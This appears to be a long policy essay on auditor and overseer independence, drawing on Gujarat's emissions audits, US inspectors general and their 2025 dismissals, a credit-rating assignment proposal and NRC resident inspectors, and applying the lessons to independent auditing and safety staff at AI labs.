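This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the evidence is weaker than the main comparison because every auditor in the changed system got the new pay at the same time. The researchers had also just reassigned auditors and shown them how the accuracy formula scored the first year's readings. Either step could account for some of the jump. The 80% fall in false passes comes from the final season, when all four parts were in force, so it does not measure what the system would achieve without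 accuracy pay.

Repeat measurements alone may also make auditors' reports more accurate, though the evidence is tentative. When the colleges began checking plants in the ordinary system, auditors whose clients had recently been checked reported more accurately, even though the plants still chose and paid them.

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of appointment. Mayors used to choose the professional auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets, until a 2011 law replaced this with a random draw. Each town switched when its auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that had switched with towns that were still waiting. After the switch, towns spent 9% more on repaying debt and their budget surpluses rose by 8%, mainly because they collected more property tax.

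The Italian reform changed more than who chose the auditor. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%, so auditors had much less reason to please the mayor. Thousands of new auditors also joined the pool. Newcomers produced most of the improvement in small towns, but larger towns, which could draw only experienced auditors, improved too. The study measures town finances, so it does not directly show that the auditors' reports became more honest.

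Vannutelli also found larger effects where auditors had more expertise. Drawing auditors at random without considering their skill could therefore undo some of the benefit of making them independent.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. National rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require auditors to be assigned at random, after excluding those with conflicts of interest. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits assigned by a project's owner, so it is unclear how widely random assignment will apply.

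### A board to assign credit ratings

The United States considered a similar system for credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely a borrower is to repay. The company that issues a bond normally picks the agency and pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high grades to many mortgage-backed bonds that later lost much of their value. In May 2010 the Senate passed a plan, championed by Senator Al Franken, to stop issuers of such bonds from choosing the agency that gave the first rating.

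The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) includes the full text of the proposal. An issuer would have had to request its first rating from a new Credit Rating Agency Board, made up mostly of investor representatives. The board would then have picked a qualified agency by lottery, rotation or some other method that ignored the issuer's preference. An agency could have refused a job if it explained why in writing. The board would have reviewed each agency's performance at least once a year and used the results to help decide how much work to give it.

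This plan would have changed less than the Gujarat trial did. The issuer would still have paid the agency, and agencies would have set their own fees unless the board decided to regulate them. After the first rating, the issuer could have bought more ratings from agencies it chose, so an agency hoping for that business would still have had a reason to be lenient. The ratings' accuracy would also have been harder to check, because a bond may take years to default, while a second team can remeasure a plant's emissions within days.

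The pool of agencies was also a problem. The three largest, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings on these bonds. A lottery limited to those three would have kept the market concentrated, while a wider one would have sent work to agencies with much less experience rating such bonds.

S&P and two trade groups opposed the plan. S&P's president, Douglas Peterson, warned that it could create new conflicts of interest and be costly and slow to introduce (Carrier Management, 2013). The Financial Services Roundtable called it "costly, imperfect, and untested". SIFMA argued in *The SEC's Credit Ratings Roundtable* (2013) that every way of paying for ratings brings its own conflicts. That is true, since investors who pay for ratings may also want particular results, but some conflicts may do more harm than others.

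On the other side, Hall (2013), in *Opening Statement of Stephen Hall*, urged the SEC to adopt the plan without delay, arguing that other reforms would not do enough about conflicts of interest. He spoke for Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns on financial regulation.

Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, required the SEC to study the plan and then adopt it unless the SEC decided that another system would serve investors better. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's staff weighed three options in their December 2012 report: an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC programme, and other ways of paying rating agencies. They recommended a public discussion as the next step.

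The SEC held that discussion in May 2013. It produced no consensus, and most of the invited ratings and finance companies opposed assignment, according to the Star Tribune's *Franken's plan for ratings reform finds no SEC consensus*. The SEC did not create the board.

### Assigning auditors to six AI labs

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends something similar for AI, with a regulator or accreditation body choosing auditors, or a central fund paying them. But a random draw needs enough suitable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial, and far fewer organisations can audit the most advanced AI labs. Brundage and colleagues note that excluding every expert with ties to the labs could leave too few auditors, but including them without safeguards creates obvious conflicts of interest.

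Suppose a public body must assign six qualified firms to six labs, and each firm has enough staff to audit one lab a year. If no firm has a conflict of interest, there are 720 ways to match them. Now suppose the body bars each firm from auditing any lab that the firm has advised or in which its senior staff own shares.

| Lab (invented example) | Firms without a conflict | Possible auditor if each firm takes one lab | Possible auditor if each firm can take two |
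|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3, 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| E | 4, 5 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| F | 2, 5, 6 | 6 | 2, 5 or 6 |

Only two of the 720 matchings remain. Lab C must have Firm 3, which leaves Firm 4 for Lab D and Firm 5 for Lab E. Labs A and B must each have one of Firms 1 and 2, so Lab F gets Firm 6. The draw now decides only whether Lab A or Lab B gets Firm 1.

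Four of the labs therefore know their auditor in advance, and will have the same one every year unless the conflicts change. That gives each lab and its auditor time to grow close, which random assignment was supposed to prevent. Under a rotation limit, Lab C would have no auditor once Firm 3 had to leave.

A lab could also use the conflict rules to choose its auditor. If Lab A preferred Firm 2, it could hire Firm 1 for a small consulting job. Firm 1 would then have a conflict, and Lab A would get Firm 2. The public body could prevent this by banning firms in the pool from selling other services to any of the six labs, but some firms might then give up auditing because consulting pays better.

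If each firm had the capacity to audit two labs, the number of possible matchings would rise from 2 to 44, and only Lab C would know its auditor in advance. The body could also relax some exclusions, for example by allowing a firm to audit a lab if staff who own shares in that lab did not work on the audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that the shortage of experts may call for different safeguards, but want any departure from best practice justified and prominently disclosed.

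Other parts of the Gujarat design could be useful even where only one firm is eligible. Lab C could not bargain over a fixed fee from a central pool, or threaten to replace Firm 3 with a more lenient auditor. A government institute could also repeat a sample of Firm 3's tests, provided the lab kept the same version of the model available. Repeating the tests would expose invented or distorted results, but could miss dangers the original tests were not designed to find.

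## Inspectors general in the US government

Inspectors general work full-time inside the federal agencies they check, so they are a closer model for an AI lab's safety staff than company auditors are. The head of an agency usually cannot stop their audits and investigations, and at the largest agencies the head cannot dismiss them.

### The 1978 act

Before the 1970s, agencies mostly relied on audit units under their own managers to catch fraud. Congress created an inspector general for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1976, after finding mismanagement in its programmes and weaknesses in its audit and investigative units. The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the idea to 12 agencies. A Senate committee wanted to remove the "inherent conflict of interest" of auditors who work for the person whose programmes they audit, according to the Congressional Research Service's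 *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). By July 2026 there were 70 inspectors general with posts created by law.

The act requires inspectors general to be chosen for their integrity and proven ability in a field such as accounting, law or investigations, regardless of political affiliation. The president nominates candidates for 35 of the 70 posts, and the Senate votes on whether to confirm them. A council of inspectors general recommends candidates, but the president can pick someone else, so the Senate is the main check on whether a nominee meets the standard.

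An inspector general works under the "general supervision" of the agency's head, who may not block an audit or investigation except, at some agencies, for reasons such as national security. The inspector general can read the agency's records, subpoena documents, question people under oath and hire staff. Some offices are large, such as the Defense Department's, which had about 1,865 civilian employees in early 2025. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and the agency decides whether to make them.

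The act also makes it harder to underfund an office unnoticed. The president's yearly budget must show Congress how much the inspector general requested alongside the amount the president proposes. If the president's amount would "substantially inhibit" the office's work, the inspector general can say so in the same document.

### Reporting to the agency and to Congress

Twice a year, inspectors general give their agency's head a summary of their work, which the head must send to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but may not change the text. Most inspectors general must also post each audit report online within three days of giving the agency the final version.

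Inspectors general have a faster way to report urgent problems. An inspector general who finds "particularly serious or flagrant" abuses must tell the agency's head immediately, and the head must pass the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. People call this report a seven-day letter. The agency's head can use that time to start fixing the problem and prepare an explanation, but cannot lawfully withhold the report.

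This system's effect is hard to measure. Michael Missal, the inspector general for Veterans Affairs from 2016 to 2025, issued almost 2,500 reports with an estimated "monetary impact" of more than $45 billion, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* that he and seven colleagues filed in 2025. Such figures estimate the savings or losses at stake if agencies follow an office's recommendations. They do not show what an ordinary audit unit would have found, or which problems the office missed.

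### Inspectors general chosen by the agency

The head of the overseen agency appoints the other 35 inspectors general. Most of them work at smaller agencies, boards and commissions.

| | Chosen by the president | Chosen by the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 35 | 35 |
| Who can remove them | The president | The agency's head or, where a board runs the agency, two-thirds of its members |
| Notice to Congress | 30 days, with detailed reasons, for 33 of them | The same, for 30 of them |
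| Budget | A separate account set by Congress | Usually part of the agency's own account |

Appointment by the agency looks weaker than appointment by the president because the agency chooses its own overseer. In 2009 Gary Kepplinger, general counsel of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, argued that overseers are more independent when the body that appoints them is further removed from the organisation they audit. Others have warned that presidential appointment could politicise the job. The Congressional Research Service describes both opinions but cites no study comparing how the two groups of inspectors general behave. Simply counting their reports would be misleading, because the president's appointees oversee much larger agencies and have better-protected budgets.

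Some inspectors general chosen by agencies are harder to remove than those chosen by the president. The Postal Service's inspector general can be removed only for a cause such as neglect of duty, and only if at least seven of its nine governors and three members of a separate commission agree. The board of the US Capitol Police must be unanimous to remove its inspector general.

Presidential appointment protects an inspector general from the agency's head, but not from the president, who normally chose that head too. This works well enough when the inspector general finds fault with a badly run programme that the president would also like to fix, but less well when the inspector general criticises something the president wants.

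### Vacancies and acting officials

When an inspector general appointed by the president leaves, a deputy named in advance becomes acting inspector general. The president may substitute someone else after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Goldsmith (2025) explains in *Trump Fired 17 Inspectors General* that the substitute must be either another Senate-confirmed inspector general or a senior employee of an inspector general's office with more than 90 days' recent service.

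Acting inspectors general have the same legal powers as permanent ones, but those who hope to get the job permanently have a reason to please whoever makes the appointment. In 2016 the council of inspectors general told Senate leaders that people would inevitably see a permanent inspector general as more independent. Some inspectors general and staff who answered a GAO survey disagreed, noting that acting officials are typically career employees who value independence. An agency could remove the incentive to please the appointer by barring acting officials from the permanent job, but it would lose some of its best-qualified candidates.

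A president can also leave a post to an acting inspector general by not nominating anyone. A 2022 law requires the president to report to Congress when a post stays vacant for a long time without a nominee. Vacancies still remained high through 2025 and 2026. The Congressional Research Service attributes this partly to the pace of nominations and of Senate action on them.

### From notice to detailed reasons

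The 1978 act let the president remove an inspector general for any reason, but required the president to tell Congress the reason. In 2008 Congress required this notice 30 days before the removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024). According to a committee report quoted in Butash's *How to Legally—and Illegally—Fire Inspectors General*, the delay would allow a "dialogue with Congress" if a removal looked politically motivated.

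The requirement to give Congress 30 days' notice did not deter President Trump in 2020, when he removed or replaced two permanent and two acting inspectors general within two months, as Garvey (2021) recounts in *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*. He gave Congress little more explanation than that he had lost confidence in them. Congress responded in 2022 with the Securing Inspector General Independence Act, which requires the president to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". The act also restricts when a president can put an inspector general on leave, because a president could otherwise give the 30 days' notice and send the inspector general home on the first day.

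The 2022 law still does not require a good reason for removing an inspector general. A president who writes a detailed letter and waits 30 days can remove one for producing an embarrassing report. The main protection is that having to explain the decision can hurt the president politically, and that depends on Congress being willing to object.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On Friday, January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed most of the presidentially appointed inspectors general. The White House personnel office told each of them in a two-sentence email that their job was over "due to changing priorities", "effective immediately". Early reports counted 17 dismissals, and some later ones counted 18. Among the cabinet departments, only Justice and Homeland Security kept their inspectors general, according to Cornett (2025), in *Report Outlines Contributions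 of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*.

Trump had given Congress no notice, and the emails contained no reasons specific to any individual. The agencies shut the inspectors general out of their offices, email and computers. Hannibal Ware, who chaired their council, wrote back that the emails were not legally sufficient to dismiss them.

Trump called the dismissals "a very common thing to do". He told reporters that he did not know the people he had dismissed, but that "some people thought that some were unfair" or were not doing their jobs. Ronald Reagan had dismissed 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general in 1981, when the law did not require advance notice, but every new president from 1989 onwards, including Trump in 2017, had kept the inspectors general he inherited.

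Congress did little in response to the firings. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Trump asking for the notice and reasons that the law required. Eight months later they had received no reply, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. The Republican, Chuck Grassley, had long defended inspectors general, but he suggested there might have been good reason for the firings. Trump's party controlled both houses, so the people best placed to punish him had political reasons not to.

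### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued on February 12, 2025, in a case named after Robert Storch of the Defense Department. According to the complaint, their agencies spent more than $5 trillion a year and employed about 80% of federal civilian and military staff. They asked the court to declare the dismissals ineffective, let them return to work and award back pay.

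According to Law360's case page, *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al*, the government replied that the law did not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before dismissing an inspector general. It also argued that the restrictions unconstitutionally intruded on the president's powers.

On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" that President Trump had violated the Inspector General Act by removing inspectors general without giving Congress proper notice. But she refused to reinstate them, because such an order requires "irreparable harm", meaning harm that a later payment could not make good. If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the proper notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later, and losing 30 days of work did not qualify as irreparable harm.

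She measured the harm by what the inspectors general had lost, which was a month in their jobs. But Congress had written the notice rule largely for its own benefit, so that it could question a dismissal before it happened. Twenty-nine Democratic senators filed a brief supporting the suit, but Congress was not a party. A notice rule is therefore weak if only the people with the least to gain from the notice go to court over it.

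Reyes left back pay undecided and paused the case until the Supreme Court had decided a related dispute about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. In *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, Greenblatt (2025), a former inspector general at the Interior Department and former chair of the council, welcomed Reyes's finding that the dismissals were illegal and said that this recognition matters in "a nation of laws". The finding may help future inspectors general make their case to Congress, but by itself it imposed no penalty on the president.

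### Who replaced them

By the time of the ruling, Trump had nominated replacements at five of the eight agencies in the suit, and the Senate had confirmed one of them, at Veterans Affairs. Acting officials ran the other offices. Goldsmith had predicted that the limits on acting officials would matter more than the notice rule, because they would make it hard for Trump to install loyalists quickly. But those limits cover only the head of each office, and by June 2026 some offices had political appointees in other management jobs. The Congressional Research Service calls this a marked departure from past practice.

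Protecting inspectors general from removal would not have stopped the administration from cutting off their council's money. In September 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds that Congress had approved for the council of inspectors general, shutting the council down for more than a month. The council hosts websites for many inspectors general, so the public temporarily lost access to reports and online forms for reporting fraud.

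Some offices then published far fewer reports than usual in the first half of the 2026 financial year, according to an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce. The dismissals may have contributed, but many offices had also lost staff, and the government was shut down for part of that period.

### The constitutional argument over removal

The Supreme Court decided the FTC case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, although the law allowed removal only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Court held by six votes to three that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed it. The Congressional Research Service expects similar protections at dozens of other commissions to be at risk (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future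 of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). On the same day, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

The argument for the president starts from Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president "the executive Power" and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully carried out. Voters can hold a president responsible for the government only if the president controls the people who run it, and the majority in *Slaughter* held that this control includes the power to dismiss them. On this view, an official whom the president cannot remove answers to nobody elected to run the government.

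Soskin (2025), one of the dismissed inspectors general, made this argument against his former colleagues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*. He accepted that Trump could remove him from the Transportation Department at any time. He wrote that inspectors general stay on under new presidents because of a tradition of presidential respect, not law, and that they endanger this tradition if they appear to favour one administration's policies. Strong removal protection can also keep a bad inspector general in place, whatever the Constitution requires.

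Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter* answered that the Constitution has no clause about removing officials, and that the founders and later generations disagreed about removal. The majority rejected that argument, but a narrower one may still succeed for inspectors general. The notice rule does not limit the president's reasons for dismissing them, and only requires the president to state those reasons and wait. Inspectors general also do not run programmes, so keeping one for another month costs the president little control over policy. Voters also need to hear about faults before they can hold a president responsible for them.

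Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who supported the 2022 limits on acting officials, expected the notice rule to fail in court. He thought that requiring substantive reasons worked like a weak form of the protection against removal in the FTC's law, and that the Supreme Court would reject any such limit on the president. He thought the limits on acting officials were more likely to survive, because Congress has more power over temporary appointments than over removals.

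How far Congress can protect inspectors general from dismissal depends largely on whether they are "principal" or "inferior" officers. Principal officers answer directly to the president, while inferior officers work under someone else whom the president appointed. *Slaughter* left open how far Congress can protect inferior officers. Goldsmith thinks inspectors general are probably inferior officers, because agency heads supervise them. Soskin thinks they are principal officers, because a federal appeals court described that supervision as "nominal" in 1994. Making inspectors general more independent of their agency heads therefore strengthens the argument that the president must be free to dismiss them.

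A ruling in October 2026 suggests that lower officials may keep more protection from dismissal. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026) considered the case of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the Justice Department had dismissed in an email citing Article II. Federal employment law required proper cause and a chance to respond. Judge Furman rejected the government's argument that these limits were unconstitutional, saying it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system, according to Wagner (2026), in *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*. The attorney general appoints prosecutors like Comey, so the ruling is probably more promising for inspectors general chosen by agency heads than for those chosen by the president.

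Even so, *Slaughter* could indirectly weaken their position. Removing the inspector general of a five-member commission takes four votes, and one party usually holds no more than three seats. If the president dismisses the two members from the other party and the rule counts only sitting members, two of the remaining three could remove the inspector general.

*Slaughter* did not settle the inspectors general's case. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and to schedule a conference for late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Reyes had already refused to return the inspectors general to work, so the practical question by then was whether they would get money, such as back pay.

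### An AI lab has no Congress

An AI lab could copy much of the 1978 act through its own rules. Its board could give the head of safety the right to see all test results and forbid the chief executive from stopping a test. If the head of safety found a serious danger, the chief executive would have to pass the warning to the board, unaltered, within seven days. The constitutional problem would not arise, because Article II does not limit how a private company or lawmakers can restrict the company's managers.

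The harder problem is finding a second body to receive the reports. Congress did little about the dismissals of inspectors general in 2025, even though it can hold hearings, change the law and withhold money. A lab would need a body with the power to act on a dismissal and no strong reason to side with the person who ordered it.

| Possible recipient | What it could do about a dismissal | Main weakness |
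|---|---|---|
| Committee of independent directors | Overrule the chief executive within days | Founders or shareholders may choose the directors |
| Separate trust that elects directors | Replace directors who allow an improper dismissal | Slow, and other shareholders may be able to overrule it |
| Government regulator | Investigate, and fine the lab or delay a release if the law allows | Needs a law, and may be open to political pressure |
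| External safety auditor | Report the dismissal and question the lab's safety claims | The lab may pay and choose the auditor |

A committee of independent directors is the best first recipient, because it can see confidential evidence and act before a model's release. But the committee is still part of the lab, and directors who owe their seats to the chief executive are in much the same position as members of Congress from the president's party. A regulator should therefore also receive notice of the dismissal and any unresolved safety warnings. Publishing everything would be riskier, since a report on a dangerous model might explain how to misuse it.

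A notice rule also needs a remedy that arrives in time. Suppose a lab plans to release a model in 10 days, and its head of safety, who earns $600,000 a year, objects. The lab's rules require 30 days' notice before a dismissal, but the chief executive dismisses the head of safety immediately and releases the model on schedule. If a court rules eight months later, as Reyes did, and awards pay for the missing notice period, the lab owes about $49,000, a trivial amount for a large AI lab to pay to remove an objection to a release.

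The rule would be much stronger if breaking it delayed the release. For example, the lab's rules could require the head of safety's written advice before any major release. If the chief executive dismissed that person without notice, the release would have to wait until the board committee had heard the objection and approved a replacement. The committee would need the power to enforce this, such as control over the final release decision. A law could also let the regulator ask a court to stop the release, so that enforcement would not depend on the dismissed employee suing.

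Lawmakers could also give the dismissed person a right to return. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets employees of listed companies win their jobs back if their employer fires them for reporting certain kinds of fraud. A similar right for safety staff would help most if they could return before the lab made the decision they had objected to.

Thirty days' notice creates a security risk at an AI lab, because the person on notice might have access to valuable models or dangerous research. The lab could suspend that access if it had evidence of a threat, but still let the person talk to the board committee and the regulator. A deputy named in advance could take over the tests. The committee should approve any suspension, since the chief executive could otherwise use one to get around the notice rule.

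## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Inspectors general belong to the agencies they check. Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants also work every day inside the organisation they oversee, but their employer is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plant. The NRC selects, trains and pays them, and only the NRC can remove them. The company that runs the plant has no formal say in these decisions.

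The NRC normally assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three, according to its inspection manual's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026). About 150 people held the job in December 2022, by the NRC's count, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

### From a trial to every site

Until the late 1970s, inspectors worked from five regional offices and travelled to the plants. They spent only about 25% of their time on site, much of it reading records, according to GAO's 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*.

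In June 1974 the NRC's predecessor began a trial that stationed inspectors near plants. The trial ran until October 1976, and staff concluded that this arrangement made better use of inspectors' time. The staff then compared five designs, ranging from the existing regional system to an inspector in the control room 24 hours a day, and recommended full-time inspectors on site. The commission agreed in June 1977, according to Callan (1997), *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, written when Callan was the NRC's executive director for operations.

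The first 20 resident inspectors started in 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. The accident sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014).

Congress worried about the new inspectors because one person might not know enough about every part of a plant, and daily contact with plant staff might weaken an inspector's objectivity. In 1980 the NRC replied that specialists from the regional offices would support the residents. To protect objectivity, it would choose experienced people, limit each posting to three years, keep residents in close touch with their supervisors and try to place at least two at each site.

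### A posting step by step

Under the NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025), a new inspector first practises each part of the job with a mentor, who decides when the trainee can do it alone. A manager then watches the trainee carry out routine inspections and judges whether the trainee is ready for a site. Finally, the trainee must explain to a board of at least three people how to resolve simulated plant problems, which the trainee receives 30 to 45 days in advance. The trainee's own supervisor cannot chair the board.

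Resident inspectors take an NRC course on site access, the plant's own safety training and a course on working around radiation so that they can enter the plant without an escort. Federal rules then entitle them to the same access as the plant's regular employees. The plant must give them free office space, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

On a typical day, a resident might visit the control room, read the operators' log, watch a test or repair and ask employees about safety concerns. Residents also read the plant's internal fault reports and check whether the faults have been fixed. They can check only a small sample of the plant's work, so they choose the work that matters most to safety. Inspectors must spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends or holidays, at times the plant cannot easily predict.

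Resident inspectors promptly tell the plant's operators about serious problems and also report them to their own managers at the NRC, who decide whether to take enforcement action. The NRC publishes inspection reports every quarter. Minor faults go into the plant's own repair system, and inspectors do not track them.

Supervisors watch for signs that a resident is losing objectivity, which the NRC defines as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" towards the plant. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Reactor Facilities* (2005), which it has since reissued, supervisors talked to residents several times a week and assessed their objectivity in writing every year. Each resident also spent at least a week a year inspecting another site. Senior NRC managers asked plant managers for feedback, which gave plants an informal way to complain about a strict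 inspector. NRC managers had to check whether a complaint was valid before acting on it.

Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, so they may meet its employees at school events or in shops. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and they must disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors.

### How long an inspector should stay

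The NRC has changed its rotation limit five times. Four of those changes loosened it, largely because relocating is expensive and many inspectors do not want to relocate.

| Year | Maximum stay | Main reason for the change | Share of a full stay left after two years of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3 years | Original limit | 33% |
| 1981 | 5 years | Moving costs and staff turnover | 60% |
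| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's advice | Depends on the stay |
| 1988 | 5 years | A fresh look at each plant | 60% |
| 1998 | 7 years | Moving costs and loss of experience | 71% |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts | 80% |

The last column assumes that an inspector needs two years to learn a plant. Residents generally told the GAO that they needed one to two years, because plants differ in design and in how their owners run them. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had looked isolated, which led them to deeper problems.

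The GAO thought the NRC should encourage inspectors to move but not require it. The NRC had estimated that moving would cost an inspector $7,700 on average, or roughly $25,000 in today's money. When the NRC began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, 17% of its reactor inspectors left within a year, compared with 3.5% the year before. The GAO suggested cheaper safeguards, such as changing a resident inspector's supervisor every three years and sending resident inspectors to other plants for two weeks at a time.

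The GAO also reported that the NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem among residents. Canada had kept inspectors at its plants for about 20 years without requiring them to rotate and had not identified a case of lost objectivity. This is weak evidence, because an inspector who has grown too friendly with a plant may fail to report problems, and the GAO described the NRC's ways of testing objectivity as limited.

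By 1997 the limit was five years again, and the NRC was losing residents faster than it could train new ones. Callan gave these figures:

| Financial year | Left the NRC | Moved to another NRC job | Total | Share of all residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 4 | 15 | 19 | 11.0% |
| 1995 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 13.5% |
| 1996 | 8 | 19 | 27 | 15.5% |
| 1997 | 17 | 22 | 39 | 22.3% |

Only one of the 17 who left the NRC in 1997 was retiring. Junior residents had been at their current site for an average of 1.36 years, down from 1.79 in 1994, and senior residents for 2.13 years, down from 2.33. The NRC often sent trainees to a plant within six months of hiring them, so they had to finish qualifying on the job.

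These figures do not show that the rotation limit caused the losses. The limit stayed at five years while turnover doubled, and with averages this low, few residents can have been close to it. The prospect of a forced move may still have discouraged people from applying or staying. Cost also mattered, since suspending the limit for two years would save the NRC an estimated $1.75 million. Callan believed that the limit had helped inspectors stay objective, but he offered no measurements to support this.

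The commission raised the limit to ten years in September 2025 because it still had trouble filling posts, according to Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2025). It also let inspectors work remotely for up to three years at the end of a posting so they wouldn't have to move immediately. Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed that year, which the NRC described as an improvement. The NRC had compared itself with other federal agencies and found none that worried about their employees' objectivity. The agency most like it, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, had dropped its time limits.

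The studies of factory and company auditors by Hugill and colleagues and by Singer and Zhang give more reason to worry about long postings. But those auditors worked for private firms that wanted to keep their clients, so the results may not apply to government inspectors, who have no clients to lose.

The NRC could use its own records to investigate the question. It could compare what residents report in their second and eighth years at a plant, and count the faults that residents missed but visiting inspectors found. The commission asked its staff to assess the ten-year limit, but only for its effect on recruitment and retention.

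### Plants pay the regulator

Nuclear plants pay for most of their own regulation. The NRC bills them for inspectors' hours and charges a yearly fee. Its 2026 fees should recover nearly all of its costs, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC's Routine Nuclear Plant License Tweaks* (2026).

Plants cannot use these payments to reward or punish an inspector. The fees go to the US Treasury, Congress sets the NRC's budget, and inspectors earn the same salary whatever they report. In this respect the system resembles the central pool in Gujarat.

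The fees give plants a reason to want less inspection. An inspector who finds a serious fault may bring in a team of colleagues, whose hours the plant also pays for. No single plant can refuse inspection, but the industry can lobby Congress and the commission for fewer inspections everywhere.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the steel vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and depended on its emergency systems.

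NRC resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout the years the hole grew. Warning signs included boric acid on the air coolers in the reactor building and fine rust that clogged the filters of radiation monitors. In 2000, plant staff wrote an internal report with a photograph of rust-coloured deposits on the reactor lid. The NRC's inspectors had access to this report, but the NRC did not act on it.

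An NRC task force concluded later in 2002 that the damage had been preventable. The NRC and the industry had not learned enough from leaks at other plants, and Davis-Besse's managers had not given safety problems enough attention. The NRC had also failed to put together the information it already had. Its regional managers considered Davis-Besse a good performer and were concentrating on plants with worse records. In 2004 the GAO criticised the NRC's inspections and assessments of the plant, and noted that NRC staff had not expected boric acid to do so much damage.

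In DeAngelo's terms, the residents mainly failed to find the fault. The reviews did not conclude that the residents had known about the hole and kept quiet. An inspector with no financial tie to the plant still needs to know what rust in a filter might mean. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had also misled the NRC about the condition of the lid. It paid a $5.45 million NRC fine and, in 2006, $28 million to avoid prosecution.

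Independence did become an issue higher up in the NRC. In late 2001, after inspectors found dangerous cracks at other plants, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring, and the NRC agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made this decision largely to limit the company's costs. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman at the time, rejected that conclusion.

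Technical support for residents remained uneven for years afterwards. In a 2014 survey by the inspector general, only 52% of residents said they received timely, high-quality help with regulatory questions. Lochbaum, who once taught at the NRC's training centre, recalled that the NRC was training a new inspector with 30 years' experience of one type of reactor to inspect the other type.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

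In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to speed up licensing, rewrite its rules and reduce unnecessary burdens from inspections. He also told it to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. An earlier order had required independent agencies, including the NRC, to send major new rules to the White House for review.

In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. A day earlier, Hanson had voted for the ten-year rotation limit (Hanson 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The law allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. After the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Slaughter*, that protection is unlikely to survive a challenge.

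The commission then reduced inspections. In 2025 it told inspectors to check the minimum number of items in each area, instead of aiming for a number between the minimum and the maximum, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). It approved further cuts in March 2026, and together these changes reduce routine inspection by 38%. The staff had proposed cutting inspection of a typical reactor from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*.

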